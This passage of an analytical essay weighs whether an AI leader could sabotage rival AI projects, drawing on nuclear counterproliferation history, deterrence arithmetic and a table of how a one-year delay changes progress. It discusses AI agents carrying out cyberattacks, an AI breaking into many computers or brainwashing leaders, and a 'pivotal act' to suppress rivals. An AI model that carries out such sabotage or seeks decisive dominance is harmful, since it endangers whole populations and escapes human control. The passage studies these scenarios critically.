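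Analysts sometimes failed to understand what they could already see. American planners mistook Iraq's plant at Ash Sharqat for a missile site, and years of satellite pictures did not reveal that a building in Syria housed a reactor. A very capable AI could compare far more images, purchases and messages than any intelligence service can, and it might break into many more computers. AI has already helped researchers understand the sabotage software fast16.

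AI agents were already carrying out rapid cyberattacks when Kreps wrote in 2025. An AI project is a more natural target for such attacks than a nuclear program was, because its product is software and its work takes place on computers that usually have to communicate with each other.

Other failures arose because nobody had the information. A photograph of a covered truck entering Pickaxe Mountain does not show its cargo, however clever the analyst. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon makes the point more generally. If a commander privately flips a coin to choose a route, an opponent of any intelligence will be unable to predict the choice, because it cannot get the data it would need. A rival can make random choices like this against a much smarter opponent, and can keep some computers off every network. An AI attacker would then need new sensors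 or human agents, as earlier attackers did.

The ability to keep attacking also depends partly on knowledge. To have a good chance of detecting ten rebuilding attempts in a row, an attacker has to detect each one about 99% of the time. An AI might come closer to that rate than human analysts, because it could watch thousands of sites without getting tired. It might also replace exposed methods of sabotage faster than a human team.

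Constant monitoring would have helped less with the other reasons attackers stopped. The United States ran short of interceptors and large penetrating bombs, and repeated attacks on Iran strained American politics and alliances. An AI could design better weapons, but Fearon points out that people would still have to build factories, agree on thousands of decisions and train forces to use the results. Software is quicker to produce and deploy, so the argument that an AI could keep attacking is strongest where it can do the whole job through computer networks. Such attacks would not reach chips on isolated networks or data centers whose owners had disconnected them after the first attack.

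Protection from retaliation is the hardest of the three shortages for intelligence to make up. The leading AI rivals have nuclear weapons, and no state has tried to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's arsenal. China has about 600 warheads. If an attacker independently had a 99% chance of disabling each one, about six would survive on average. At 99.9% each, there would still be about a 45% chance that at least one survived. An attack on the command system might disable all the warheads at once, but it might also leave them all usable, and the attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real system.

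Hendrycks and Khoja think sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence through better missile defences or new weapons. Fearon considers this unlikely. A country facing a perfect missile shield could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, along drug-trafficking routes. It could also isolate its command systems from outside networks. Fearon concedes that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders would defeat these precautions, but adds that it would also create many problems unrelated to nuclear weapons.

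A leader might avoid retaliation if the victim never detected the attack, or thought the damage too small to justify a war. Corrupting a training run might meet one of these conditions, but burning every advanced chip in the country almost certainly would not. Hospitals, banks and armed forces also use AI chips, so attacking the chips would hurt far more people than destroying a few centrifuges. A company that tried this without its government's protection would be even less able to bear the consequences.

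### What one year is worth

Defenders of the idea can reply that the attacker needs to delay its rivals only briefly. Delaying a slow weapons program by a year gains a state little, but delaying rivals by a year might give a decisive lead to a developer whose AI was improving very fast.

Suppose a country needs ten years to build a bomb and an air raid delays it by one. The attacker's forces improve a little in the extra year, but once the country has rebuilt, the attacker faces much the same problem as before.

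For AI, suppose two developers start from the same level, and the leader hands its research over to AI six months before the rival would. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If both developers get this speed-up and the leader delays the rival's start by a year, their progress looks like this, measured in years of work at the old pace:

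| Months since the leader's start | Leader | Rival without an attack | Rival after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 18 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 |

The attack's one-year delay increases the leader's advantage from five years of progress to 15, whereas at the old pace it would have added only one year. If a larger lead makes it easier to find the rival's projects, reach them and withstand a response, the first delay could help the leader impose a second. This possibility has no good nuclear parallel, because the United States did not make ten years' worth of progress in finding Soviet reactors during 1948.

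But the rival also moves quickly once it restarts. It reaches the ten-year level at 30 months instead of 18, only 12 months late. If AI at that level is dangerous in anyone's hands, the attack has postponed the danger by a year, as the raid did with the bomb. The leader has to turn its larger lead into something that works in the physical world within that year.

Fearon's point about factories and organisations applies to a system for watching and stopping rival projects. Such a system might once have needed five years of research and five of construction. If AI makes the research ten times faster but leaves the construction unchanged, the system takes five and a half years rather than one. If AI also doubles the speed of construction, it still takes three. A leader that could do everything with software would avoid most of this delay, but would depend entirely on reaching its rivals' computers.

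The example also assumes that the leader keeps working at full speed. A leader that performs a pivotal act because superintelligence is dangerous would presumably want to use some of the time gained to make its own AI safe. If it stopped development for that year, its lead would not grow while the rival rebuilt.
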